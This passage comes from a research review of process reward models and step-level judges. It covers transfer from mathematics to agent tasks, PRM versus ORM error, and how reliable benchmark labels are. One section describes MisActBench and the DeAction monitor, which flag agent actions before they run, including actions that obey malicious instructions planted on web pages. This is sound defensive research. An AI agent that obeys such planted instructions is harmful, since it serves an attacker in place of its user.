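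A later paper by some of the same researchers shows that a training method can work much better in mathematics than on agents. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) had judges write their reasoning, label each step and then predict whether the whole attempt was correct, but rewarded only the final prediction. One 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, but its first-error accuracy on AgentProcessBench rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. The paper compares this judge with published math-trained PRMs on ProcessBench, but not on AgentProcessBench.

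The two scores aren't on the same scale, but the difference in improvement is large. The paper's explanation is that a wrong final answer in mathematics usually comes from an identifiable wrong step, whereas an agent may fail because it left something out, gathered too little evidence or explored without getting anywhere. Learning to predict failure therefore teaches a judge less about which step was wrong. A larger Qwen3 model gained 17 points on GAIA but lost three on HotpotQA. With 250 trajectories per subset, the drop could easily be due to chance.

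### Choosing the best of eight attempts

Fan and colleagues also tested whether step labels help choose among eight attempts at a GAIA question. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, so the table gives the number answered correctly. A majority vote would get 26 right, and a perfect judge would get 41.

| Judge | First attempt judged successful | Most +1 steps | Highest share of +1 steps | Success verdict, then step labels |
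|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 20 | 22 | 25 | 23 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 19 | 24 | 26 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25 | 20 | 24 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 30 | 27 | 29 | 34 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 30 | 26 | 29 | 31 |

The method in the last column keeps the attempts that the judge accepts as successful, then uses the step labels to choose among them. It beat the method in the first column for all five judges, by between one and eight questions. But the first-column method is a weak comparison because it simply takes the first accepted attempt. Comparing against a majority vote among the accepted attempts would better show whether the step labels add anything. Only DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking and Gemini-3-Flash beat a plain majority vote by more than one question.

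The team then repeated the last method without the error-propagation rule, so that judges assessed each step independently. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking fell from 34 correct answers to 27 and Gemini-3-Flash from 31 to 28, while DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking rose from 26 to 28. Fan and colleagues conclude that the rule helps when a judge is good enough to follow the consequences of an error. This is plausible because the rule gives a low score to an attempt that goes wrong early and never recovers, even if its later steps are sound on their own. But only the seven-question drop is large enough to offer much evidence, and it comes from one judge.

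### Judging actions before they run

Fan and colleagues cite the danger of irreversible actions as one reason for AgentProcessBench, but its judges see the result of every action. A high score therefore doesn't show that a judge could stop a harmful action in time. In the Action Judge benchmark from *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), the judge sees only the task, the tool descriptions, the history and the proposed action, not the action's result or any later messages.

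MisActBench, from *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026), also tests judges before the action runs, but the judges must decide whether it is aligned with the user's task. An aligned action serves the user's own instruction, does no unauthorised or unwanted harm, and could reasonably contribute to the task. It doesn't have to be efficient or successful, so a failed attempt that AgentProcessBench might label 0 or −1 can still be aligned. The benchmark has 2,264 labelled actions from 558 computer-use trajectories. Of the 1,000 misaligned actions, 562 follow malicious instructions planted in places such as web pages, 210 cause harm through the agent's own mistakes, and 228 are harmless but irrelevant. Always answering "aligned" would be right 55.8% of the time, while always answering "misaligned" would have an F1 of about 61%. Two earlier methods, which the team adapted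 to computer use, had F1 scores of 58% to 67%, barely better than flagging every action. The team's own method, DeAction, has a language model look for planted instructions and predict the action's consequences before giving a verdict. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, it had an F1 of 82.8%. It caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of its flags were correct. It was best at detecting actions that followed malicious instructions, which often leave visible clues on the screen, and had more trouble with the agent's own mistakes.

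## Why judges trained on mathematics fail on other tasks

No published experiment isolates the cause, but several narrow it down. The best-supported explanation is that these judges' training included no examples of good and bad steps in other subjects, and that many of the judges started from models too weak to judge such steps unaided. Little evidence suggests that training on mathematics makes a judge worse elsewhere. When researchers compared a math-trained judge with the exact model it started from, the judge did slightly better on average, even outside mathematics.

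### Missing examples from other subjects

If math-trained judges fail on other subjects because they lack examples, training them on such examples should help. Zeng and colleagues tested this by training VersaPRM. They took at most 500 questions per subject from MMLU-Pro, 5,750 in all, and kept them separate from the test questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions to each question, which yielded 84,098 usable solutions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then looked for the first bad step in each solution, meaning one that was wrong, hard to verify, off-topic or a dead end. It found a bad step in 47,163 of the solutions. The team labelled the steps before it as correct and discarded the steps after it.

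VersaPRM's labelling model also received the right answer, with instructions to mark any step that contradicted it as bad. The labels therefore reflect the outcome as well as the reasoning. The team checked 90 solutions by hand and estimated that about 75% of the full set had correct labels.

VersaPRM started from a PRM that its developers had trained on PRM800K, so the judge can be compared before and after the new training. The table shows how many points each version added to a plain vote over 16 solutions.

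| Subject | Before (mathematics only) | After (14 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Law | +0.97 | +7.93 |
| Chemistry | +1.80 | +7.46 |
| Mathematics | +3.00 | +6.47 |
| Physics | +2.94 | +6.34 |
| Biology | +1.00 | +4.62 |
| Philosophy | +0.47 | +4.30 |
| Economics | +0.40 | +2.27 |
| Health | +1.14 | +2.14 |
| History | +0.67 | +1.47 |
| **All except mathematics** | +1.10 | +3.68 |

The largest gain was in law, where VersaPRM improved by 7.9 points and Math-Shepherd by 1.3. VersaPRM's gain amounts to between 11 and 12 of the 145 law questions. If the weighted vote changed the outcome on 25 questions, the margin of error would be nearly seven points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

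Scores in mathematics also improved, by 3.5 points, more than the average gain in other subjects. The lack of other subjects in the earlier training data can't explain the improvement in mathematics. Some of the benefit probably came from training on MMLU-Pro questions and on solutions by the same Llama model that wrote the test solutions.

Zeng and colleagues separated the two effects by training two more judges on equal amounts of data, one on only the mathematics questions and the other on a random sample from all subjects. The question format and the solution writer were the same for both, but the judge trained on the mixed sample did better outside mathematics and slightly better in it. This is the best-controlled evidence that a variety of subjects matters. However, the experiment measured success in voting, and VersaPRM's large voting gain in chemistry didn't come with better error-finding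 on LSR-Ben.

Two other versions show how the starting model affects performance. One began from the general Llama model, with no earlier training on PRM800K, and did about as well as VersaPRM outside mathematics, so VersaPRM's earlier mathematical training made little difference there. The other began from a PRM built on a Qwen model specialised in mathematics and did worse, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to the Qwen model's limited general knowledge.

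Judges trained on mathematics lack more than subject knowledge, since a few hundred questions can't teach a model much law. Pisano and Navigli found that training on planning puzzles improves judges in biology and medicine without teaching them anything about either subject. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had similar success training on 40,000 steps of formal logic and formal proofs. A program can check each of these steps exactly. Suppose the premises are "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A". If a step concludes B, the program tests whether the premises could all be true while B is false. They can't, so the step is correct. If a step concludes C from only B and "A implies B", the program finds a case where both are true and C is false, so the step is wrong.

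The resulting judge also caught errors in everyday language. In one problem, Lisa saw Sarah at the office from 11am to 2pm, and the task is to work out when Sarah could have gone to an art show. One solution step gave 11am to 2pm as the only option that fits, although Sarah was at the office then. The untrained Llama model scored that step 0.94 out of 1, and the same model scored it 0.06 after training on logic and proofs. The training also made the judge too strict. Its score for one correct step fell from 1.00 to 0.68, apparently because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44.

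### Scoring steps instead of whole answers

The failures may come from scoring steps at all. Step scoring suits mathematics because people can label the steps fairly reliably and the solutions are often short. Lee and colleagues' comparison of PRMs and ORMs helps test this explanation, because they started all four kinds of judge from the same models and trained them on the same solutions, taken from PRM800K for mathematics and from VersaPRM's data for the 14 subjects. For the critique-writing judges, they had another model write sample critiques and kept those whose verdicts matched the labels.

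Scoring steps helped the scores-only judges in mathematics but not across the 14 subjects. The critique-writing PRM did worst of the four judges across those subjects. Lee and colleagues give two reasons for this.

One is that errors accumulate over long solutions. The effect is easiest to see when a judge multiplies its step scores, because the logarithm of the product is a sum:

log(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_T

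If each of T terms has an independent error with variance σ², their sum has an error variance of Tσ². A solution with four times as many steps therefore has twice the typical error. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that the expected squared error of a PRM's log score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, provided that errors on nearby steps aren't too strongly correlated. They also show that the error of an ORM, which gives a single score, has a limit that doesn't depend on length, under an assumption about how variable the ORM's errors are.

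The measurements only partly support this. As solutions got longer, both kinds of PRM became worse than the ORMs at predicting whether an answer was right. Lee and colleagues also compared each judge's gain over a plain vote with the average solution length in each subject. The correlation was −0.61 for the critique-writing PRM, −0.06 for the scores-only PRM, and 0.32 and 0.40 for the ORMs. With 14 subjects, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in size to be distinguishable from zero, so only the result for the critique-writing PRM is good evidence.

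PRMs also penalise solutions that recover from a mistake, because their training stops at the first wrong step. In ProcessBench, 15.3% of solutions contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. PRMs were worse than ORMs at predicting that these answers were right, and larger PRMs were worse than smaller ones. Giving such solutions low scores is a disadvantage when choosing answers, but it is correct when the task is to find errors.

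The other reason is noisy labels. Lee and colleagues flipped some of PRM800K's labels at random, which made the scores-only PRM much worse. Since about a quarter of VersaPRM's training solutions probably have a wrong label, noise could well have worsened the PRMs' results in the 14-subject test.

The critique-writing PRM handled flipped labels well, so something else must explain its poor results. Lee and colleagues point to how its training critiques were filtered. The filter kept a critique only if it matched the label of every step up to the first error. This is harder for long solutions, so many of those were removed. The remaining solutions differed in length from the test solutions by about 3.1 steps on average, compared with 0.5 for the critique-writing ORM. Subjects with a larger mismatch tended to show smaller gains. But when the team improved the labels or loosened the filter, the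 mismatch hardly shrank and the judge did no better, so the evidence for this explanation is still only a correlation.

These results don't explain why math-trained judges fail. After training on all 14 subjects, the scores-only PRM beat a plain vote by 8.4 points, so step scoring works outside mathematics when a judge has suitable training. To find out whether step scoring makes transfer harder, researchers would have to train an ORM and a PRM on mathematics alone and test both on other subjects. Lee and colleagues trained both on mathematics but tested them only on mathematics.

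### Progress instead of correctness

In agent tasks, a step may be good because it brings the agent closer to its goal rather than because it is true. For example, an agent may have to log in before it can post a comment. Opening the login page is neither true nor false, and it takes the agent away from the page where the comment belongs, but the agent can't post without logging in. *AgentPRM* therefore proposes that a judge estimate an action's "promise" and "progress".

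Promise is the expected final reward after the agent takes action aₜ in situation sₜ. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, promise is the probability of success:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = expected final reward after action aₜ

Progress is the amount by which the action improves on the average action the agent might have taken:

A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)

Here V(sₜ) is the average of Q over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely it is to take each one. If actions have predictable results and the reward comes only at the end, V(sₜ) equals the promise of the previous action. Progress is then just the change in promise:

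A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of posting its comment. Opening the login page raises the chance to 60%, so that action has a promise of 0.6 and progress of +0.1. If the agent then opens an unrelated page and the chance falls to 45%, that action has a promise of 0.45 and progress of −0.15.

The judge outputs one score per action, Mₜ. Training minimises the average of a loss with a term for each quantity:

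Loss = ½(Mₜ − Qₜ)² + β[(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) − (Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁)]²

Qₜ is the estimated promise used as the training target, and β is the weight of the progress term, which is 1 in the experiments. Progress is the difference between two promises, so a judge that estimated promise perfectly would gain nothing from the progress term. Because real estimates are imperfect, the term can help by penalising errors in the estimated change in promise from one action to the next.

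Math-Shepherd's method would estimate how promising each step is by rerunning the agent many times from that step. *AgentPRM* instead uses 16 complete attempts per task. It sets the training target for the last action to the actual reward and calculates earlier targets from the judge's current scores for the actions that follow. Rerunning the agent from every step took 1.9 times as many tokens on a simulated shopping site and 2.8 times as many in a grid world, and produced slightly worse judges.

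The table shows how a small Qwen model performed when different judges guided its widest search in the experiments. The promise-only judge learned step values without the progress term.

| Task | ORM | Promise only | Promise and progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| TextCraft (making Minecraft items) | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| BabyAI (grid world) | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
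| GSM8K (mathematics) | 72.9 | 71.2 | 73.4 |

The combined judge had a large lead on two of the agent tasks and a small one in mathematics, as one would expect if progress matters more for agents. Removing only the progress term also lowered performance on the agent tasks.

These experiments don't include a math-trained judge, so they don't show that a different meaning of "correct" causes the failure. Math-Shepherd's results also suggest that this difference isn't the complete explanation. Its labels already estimate promise, because they depend on whether a solution can still reach the right answer, yet it chose between tool calls no better than chance.

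### Weak starting models and unfamiliar input

General models of similar size also scored near chance on ToolPRMBench, so the math-trained judges may have failed because their base models were too weak for the task. Math-Shepherd, for example, started from Mistral-7B, a 2023 model.

Unfamiliar input may add to the problem, since a tool call looks nothing like a line of algebra. But it doesn't always prevent transfer. Kamoi and colleagues trained judges on symbols, and the judges still improved on ordinary language, perhaps because their output in both cases was a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect".

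Comparing a judge with its own starting model shows more directly whether mathematical training does harm. Kamoi and colleagues had each judge choose among seven solutions to each unseen question. The tasks were language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), MMLU-Pro questions without mathematics, and three puzzle tasks on schedules, swapped objects and word sorting.

| Judge | Language inference (%) | MMLU-Pro without mathematics (%) | Puzzles (%) |
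|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 47.8 | 56.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama, mathematics (Mistral solutions) | 52.2 | 56.8 | 74.0 |
| Llama, mathematics (DeepSeek solutions) | 50.8 | 57.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama, formal logic and proofs | 55.6 | 54.8 | 80.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 58.4 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen, mathematics (PRM800K) | 56.4 | 62.0 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 56.8 | 60.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen, formal logic and proofs | 58.4 | 60.4 | 70.7 |

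Both math-trained Llama judges did at least as well as the untrained model on all three averages. The math-trained Qwen judges had mixed results, but they are less suitable for comparison because they started from a Qwen model specialised in mathematics, not the general one in the table.

Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, ran a similar comparison on seven tasks, mostly the same ones. The untrained Llama model averaged 52.8%, and two versions trained on other step data, apparently the same math-trained judges, averaged 55.7% and 57.5%. Scores can only be compared within each paper, because the absolute numbers differ widely between the two. On the schedule puzzles, for instance, the untrained Llama model scores 90.4% in one and 41.2% in the other. Both papers, however, found that the Llama judges improved with training.

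A larger starting model may allow more transfer. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one PRM on mathematics and another on code, both from Qwen2.5-72B. Three models each wrote four or eight programs for every problem in four coding benchmarks, and each PRM chose among them. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, a majority vote scored 60.8%, the code-trained PRM 62.6% and the math-trained PRM 63.6%. The math-trained PRM beat the code-trained one in eight combinations and trailed it in two.

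Chen and colleagues conclude that PRMs generalise well from mathematics to code. Their result shows that a math-trained judge can succeed on another task, but code is probably closer to mathematics than law or web browsing is. The team also used language models to label the code, and poor labels could have weakened the code-trained PRM. Without a score for the untrained 72-billion-parameter model, we cannot tell how much of the success came from the mathematical training.

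### Narrow training and reinforcement learning

Training a judge on any narrow set of tasks can make it worse at others. Li and colleagues found this when they trained three judges from Qwen3-4B on 542 pairs of tool calls from BFCL and ToolSandbox. They tested the judges on new pairs from those two sources and on two sources not used in training, GTA and ToolTalk.

ToolPRM-Base learned to name the better action directly. ToolPRM-CoT learned to write a short explanation first, modeled on GPT-5-mini's. Both had supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. ToolPRM-GRPO added reinforcement learning. It wrote eight responses to each pair of actions and received a reward of 1 for each response that chose the correct action. Training then made responses that scored above the group's average more likely.

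| Judge | BFCL (%) | ToolSandbox (%) | GTA, unseen (%) | ToolTalk, unseen (%) | Relative change on unseen sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 30.1 | 37.8 | 63.5 | 66.2 | – |
| ToolPRM-Base | 47.7 | 77.7 | 38.1 | 65.1 | −20.4% |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 57.7 | 83.0 | 55.1 | 56.9 | −13.6% |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 86.4 | 70.0 | 84.7 | 73.3 | +21.8% |

The last column shows how each judge's average on GTA and ToolTalk differs from the untrained model's. The changes are −13.3, −8.9 and +14.2 percentage points. Almost all of ToolPRM-Base's drop came from GTA, where it made 45 correct choices out of 118, compared with 75 for the untrained model. That is worse than guessing, so it had probably learned a preference that suited its training pairs but misled it on GTA. ToolPRM-GRPO got 100 of the same pairs right. Its improvement on ToolTalk was only six pairs out of 86, which could be luck.

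Li and colleagues conclude that supervised training overfits and that reinforcement learning produces more robust judges. But their evidence comes from one small model and two unseen sources, and the supervised judges did better on ToolSandbox than ToolPRM-GRPO, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

Most math-trained PRMs also had supervised training on a single subject, so the same thing could have happened to them. The Llama comparisons suggest that it mostly didn't. One possible reason is that PRM800K has about 800,000 step labels, while Li and colleagues had only 542 pairs. None of these studies tested whether reinforcement learning would help a math-trained judge transfer to tool calls.

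Transfer in the other direction, from logic to mathematics, also depends on how one measures it. Chi and Wang start with a chain of logical steps that a program has verified. They replace one step with an error, such as a rule applied backwards, and recompute the later steps as if the error were true. For most kinds of error, the program confirms that the altered step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Finally, they turn both chains into ordinary language with the same names and setting, so the chains differ mainly in their reasoning.

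The Llama model averaged 4.1 on ProcessBench before training, 10.0 after training on 5,000 of these examples, and 19.2 after 20,000. Chi and Wang describe this as preliminary evidence of transfer, but a blind judge that favoured one early step could also score about 19. The untrained model scored lower than uniform guessing would, which suggests that it gave nearly the same verdict every time. Some of the increase may only mean that training made its verdicts less one-sided.

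Kamoi and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they measure the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct step above a randomly chosen wrong one, which doesn't depend on how readily the judge flags steps. Guessing gives 50%. On ProcessBench, training on formal logic and proofs raised this probability from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. But half of the training steps came from formal proofs about grade-school mathematics problems, so the improvement isn't purely transfer from another subject.

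### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

A better test would compare copies of one capable general model. One copy would get no training as a judge, one would train on mathematics, one on another subject such as law, and one on a mixture of subjects. Every trained copy would have the same number of labelled steps, the same solution-writing model, and the same labelling and training methods. All the copies would then judge human-labelled steps in every subject, and the test would report separately how often each copy caught errors and how often it accepted correct steps.

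If training on mathematics does harm, the copy trained on mathematics should do worse in law than the untrained copy. If the problem is a lack of legal examples, those two copies should perform about equally, and the copy trained on law should beat both. Repeating the experiment with models of different sizes would show how much the result depends on the starting model. VersaPRM's comparison of equal-sized training sets comes closest to this design for academic subjects, and Chen and colleagues' work comes closest for code, but both measure voting and lack an untrained copy.

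Agent tasks need one more comparison because both the subject and what makes a step good change when a math-trained judge is used on them. Researchers could label the same set of agent actions once for correctness and once for progress, then train a copy of the model on each set of labels. If both copies guided an agent equally well, the change in what makes a step good would be an unlikely cause of the judge's failure.

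## How reliable the benchmark labels are

A clean comparison of judges across subjects would need human-labelled steps, and people often disagree about whether a step is right. When labels are wrong, a good judge loses points for correct verdicts, and a judge that repeats the labellers' mistakes can gain points. Most of the published evidence on label quality is about how often labellers agree rather than how often they are right.

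### Agreement, kappa and accuracy

Inter-annotator agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. Some of it comes from luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Only 6.5% of the attempts in AgentRewardBench have side effects. Two labellers who each flagged 6.5% of attempts at random would agree on 88% of them (0.065² + 0.935²), for a kappa of 0. On a question where each labeller used both labels equally often, 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

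Agreement and kappa can move in opposite directions. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had two annotators judge whether web agents had succeeded at 103 tasks, first without help and then after seeing an automatic verifier's verdict. Agreement rose from 79.6% to 82.5%, but kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53. Nearly all the changed labels went from success to failure, so failures became a larger majority and the agreement expected by chance rose from about 53% to 63%.

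Two labellers can agree and both be wrong, for example when they overlook the same detail. Suppose each labeller mislabels a fraction e of items that have two possible labels, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is (1 − e)² + e². The 89.3% agreement in AgentRewardBench would then mean that each labeller is wrong about 5.7% of the time. If labellers tend to make the same mistakes, the true error rate could be much higher at the same level of agreement.

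### The effect of random label errors

Suppose a judge is right about a fraction a of the items on a two-way test, and a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random. The judge scores a point when both it and the label are right, with probability a(1 − e), or when both are wrong, with probability (1 − a)e. Adding these gives:

measured accuracy = a(1 − 2e) + e

| True accuracy (%) | 5% of labels wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
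|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 90 | 80 |
| 80 | 77 | 74 | 68 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 32 | 34 | 38 |

If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90% and a guesser still scores 50%. Random errors move all other scores towards 50% and multiply the gap between any two judges by 1 − 2e, where e is the fraction of wrong labels. As long as e is below one half, these errors don't push a better-than-chance judge below 50% or put a worse judge ahead of a better one, except by luck on a small test.

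In first-error detection, a judge's wrong answer rarely matches a wrong label. Measured accuracy is therefore close to a(1 − e), where a is the judge's true accuracy and e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. If 10% of the labels were wrong, a judge that is right 80% of the time would score a little over 72%.

The formula also gives an upper limit on the share of wrong labels. If a judge scores 90%, no more than about 10% of the labels can be wrong at random, because otherwise even a perfect judge would score lower. This limit doesn't hold if the judge shares the labellers' mistakes. A judge that copied every wrong label would score 100%, higher than a perfect judge. Shared mistakes are plausible when a language model helped to produce the labels, or when the same difficult items mislead both people and models.

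### How ProcessBench settled disagreements

The experts who labelled ProcessBench had doctoral-level mathematical training and had to pass an exam before they started. Three of them labelled each solution independently. If they disagreed, Zheng and colleagues added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same answer. They discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed, which contributed to an overall discard rate of about 30%.

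The table shows how often the first three experts agreed on the solutions that remained, in percent.

| Problem set | Flawed solutions | Flawless solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7 | 95.9 |
| MATH | 59.4 | 91.9 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8 | 85.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8 | 80.1 |

Three people guessing at random would agree on a typical flawed Omni-MATH solution only about 1% of the time, so an agreement rate of 47.8% still reflects a good deal of skill. But these figures exclude the discarded solutions, on which the first three experts never agreed. With those included, those three experts agreed on only about 46% of solutions across the four sets.

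The voting rule removes solutions on which no answer gets three of the five votes, such as a split of two, two and one. It keeps every solution on which the experts are divided between only two answers, because one of the two always gets at least three votes. If 60% of experts would place the first error at step 4 and 40% at step 5, the final label would be step 5 about 32% of the time. Among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remain, 26.6% needed all five experts, which means that two of the five disagreed with the final label.

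Discarding disputed solutions makes the labels more reliable but the test less representative. The remaining errors are probably more clear-cut than those in an average model-written solution, so a judge's score may overstate how well it would do in practice. The effect is probably largest on Olympiad problems, where experts disagreed most.

The experts also saw reference solutions, because Zheng and colleagues had found that even doctoral students in mathematics hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. A reference makes mistakes easier to spot, but it could also lead an expert to fault a valid approach that differs from it. The team removed solutions that had a wrong final answer but in which the experts had found no error, a clear labelling failure. These made up less than 1% of cases and came mostly from Olympiad problems. A check like this can't catch cases where an expert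 names the wrong step or misses an error in a solution with a right answer.

### Labels written by language models

Sources disagree on whether PRMBench counts as human-annotated. Song and colleagues describe its annotation as "Synthetic + Human", while Fan and colleagues list it as not human-annotated. GPT-4o inserted the errors and labeled them, and five volunteers with bachelor's degrees reviewed only 10% of the samples, or about 620.

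The volunteers checked whether the altered solution in each sample was plausible and contained the right kind of error, and whether it differed from the original. Over 92% of the samples passed the first check and over 98% passed the second. If the unchecked samples are similar, up to about 500 of the 6,216 would fail the first check. The volunteers didn't have to confirm the label of every step, so a sample could pass with some steps mislabelled.

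In one published example, the problem needs a product of sines, but GPT-4o inserted a detour that uses the formula for a sum of sines. In its explanation, GPT-4o identified steps 8 to 13 as the mistake, but the labels mark steps 8 to 15 as wrong. The sum formula in step 9 is correct, and so is the remark in step 14 that the detour doesn't help with the product. Gemini 2.0 Thinking accepted both steps and lost credit for each, which is fair only if a true but useless step counts as an error.

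The human score of 83.8 on PRMBench doesn't show how accurate the labels are. Three volunteers judged 450 samples, each taking three of the nine categories, so only one person judged each sample. The shortfall from 100 could come from the volunteers' mistakes, wrong labels or both. PRMBench also inherits any errors in the PRM800K solutions it started from. Zeng and colleagues' VersaPRM paper puts the accuracy of PRM800K's labels at around 80%, but its source is only a GitHub discussion.

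The reliability estimate of about 75% for VersaPRM's own training labels comes from a check of 90 solutions, three for each of 30 questions. The checkers agreed with the labelling model on 83% of the 30 solutions it had passed and 70% of the 60 in which it had found an error. Weighting these rates by how common each verdict is in the full set gives 76%, with a margin of error of about nine points.

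The labels also depended heavily on the instructions. When the team removed the right answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the prompt, agreement on the solutions originally passed fell from 83% to 7%, apparently because the model found fault with nearly all of them. The team removed both at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Errors in these labels affect what VersaPRM learned, but not how its voting results are graded, which uses only MMLU-Pro's answer key.

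### Human verdicts on web agents

For AgentRewardBench, Lù and colleagues measured agreement only on GPT-4o's attempts at WebArena tasks. If the four agents made equal numbers of WebArena attempts, the sample was about 80 of the 1,106 test attempts, and the margin of error on the 89.3% agreement is about seven points. That figure also covers only whether an attempt succeeded. Agreement could be lower on research tasks on the live web, or on VisualWebArena, where success may depend on a small detail in a picture.

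Rosset and colleagues later had one expert check some of the success labels. Agents had stopped on their own in 595 of the 1,302 attempts, and the original labellers had marked 312 of these as successes. The expert reviewed 30 attempts drawn at random from what the team calls the "highest quality" successes, a term it doesn't define. Eight of the 30 were failures by the team's guidelines. In one, the agent was supposed to open the listing whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened one with a phone screenshot.

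Eight out of 30 is 27%, with a 95% interval from about 14% to 44%. This is the share of success labels that were wrong. Rosset and colleagues call it a false positive rate, but that term normally means the share of failures that were labelled as successes. It is unclear how the 30 attempts were selected, so applying even this wide range to all the success labels is risky. The expert didn't review any attempts labelled as failures, so the audit can't show how many real successes the original labellers missed.

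If the labellers made independent errors on 5.7% of attempts, only about 5% of the success labels in this group would be wrong, well below the audit's range. The labellers may have tended to overlook the same failures, or the auditor may have applied a stricter standard.

False success labels can lower a strict judge's measured recall and raise a lenient judge's measured precision. WebJudge accepted 47.8% of the labelled successes. If 27% of those labels were wrong and it had rejected every one of them, its recall on real successes would be about 65%. At the same error rate, GPT-4o's precision would fall from 69.8% to about 51% if it had accepted false successes as readily as real ones.

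### Labellers who saw a model's opinion

Step labels for agents are harder to produce. In early trials for AgentProcessBench, annotators had trouble labelling complex tool use consistently. Fan and colleagues therefore gave them official solutions and suggested labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and told them to check each step for themselves. The expert annotators agreed 89.1% of the time (a kappa of 0.767) and settled their disagreements by discussion.

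Seeing the same suggestions could make two people agree more often without making them more accurate. To test for this, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 trajectories without the suggestions. The new labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps. The team concludes that the suggestions mainly made the work easier and introduced little systematic bias.

The five-point difference doesn't settle the question, because the suggestions may have helped the first group notice real mistakes or may have drawn both experts towards the same wrong labels. The two figures also measure different kinds of agreement: the 89.1% is between two individuals before discussion, while the 84.06% is between new labels and the final, discussed ones.

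The final labels matched each of the three models' suggestions on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the experts didn't copy any one model. They could still have followed the models on steps where they were unsure. The benchmark also tests two of these models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, as judges, but neither seems to have gained a large advantage, since Gemini-3-Flash supplied no suggestions and outscored both.

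Rosset and colleagues' two-stage test shows how much a model's judgment can change human labels. Their verifier writes a list of criteria for each task, then uses the most relevant screenshots to decide whether the agent met them. After seeing the verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome labels. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure.

Some of these changes corrected real mistakes. One agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator trusted the agent's answer because the agent had applied the right search filters, but the verifier found a cheaper car in the results. In another task, an agent found the names of a set of Brooklyn maps but never gave them to the user. The annotator wrote that they had initially given "too much credit for workflows that looked mostly correct". If the AgentRewardBench labellers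 had the same tendency, it would help explain the false successes in the audit.

The changes also affect the team's main claim, that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. On success, the kappa of 0.58 behind that claim comes from labels that people gave after seeing the verifier's output. With their earlier, independent labels, the verifier's kappa was only 0.39, compared with 0.57 between the two annotators. The verifier's true agreement with people may be somewhere in between, since the independent labels contain mistakes that the verifier caught and the later ones may reflect some deference to it.

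### Agreement on process and on outcome

Annotators in the same study also judged how well the agent had carried out each task, disregarding obstacles it couldn't control. An agent that finds the right product but can't add it to the cart because of a login page succeeds on process but fails on outcome. The table shows how often the two annotators agreed before seeing the verifier's output.

| Question | Agreement (%) | Kappa |
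|---|---|---|
| Outcome: would a reasonable user consider the task done? | 79.6 | 0.57 |
| Process: did the agent carry out the task well? | 72.8 | 0.45 |
| Process: did it earn at least 80% of the points on the criteria? | 68.9 | 0.36 |

Rosset and colleagues conclude that judging process is inherently more subjective than judging outcome. The gap between the first two rows is only seven tasks out of 103, which could be chance, but the verifier also agreed with people less on process than on outcome. Its kappa was 0.64 on outcome and 0.59 on process for 140 attempts that the team labelled itself, and 0.58 on outcome and 0.43 on process for the 106 attempts labelled by outside annotators. The 80% cut-off adds some disagreement, because two annotators who give 75% and 85% are counted as disagreeing.

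Here, a process label is one verdict on a whole attempt, so the finding doesn't show that labels for individual steps are less reliable than outcome labels. Annotators agreed more often on single steps in AgentProcessBench, but they had model suggestions and a fixed rule for steps that depend on an earlier mistake. A clear rule can raise agreement even when the right label is debatable.

### The strange scores on BFCL

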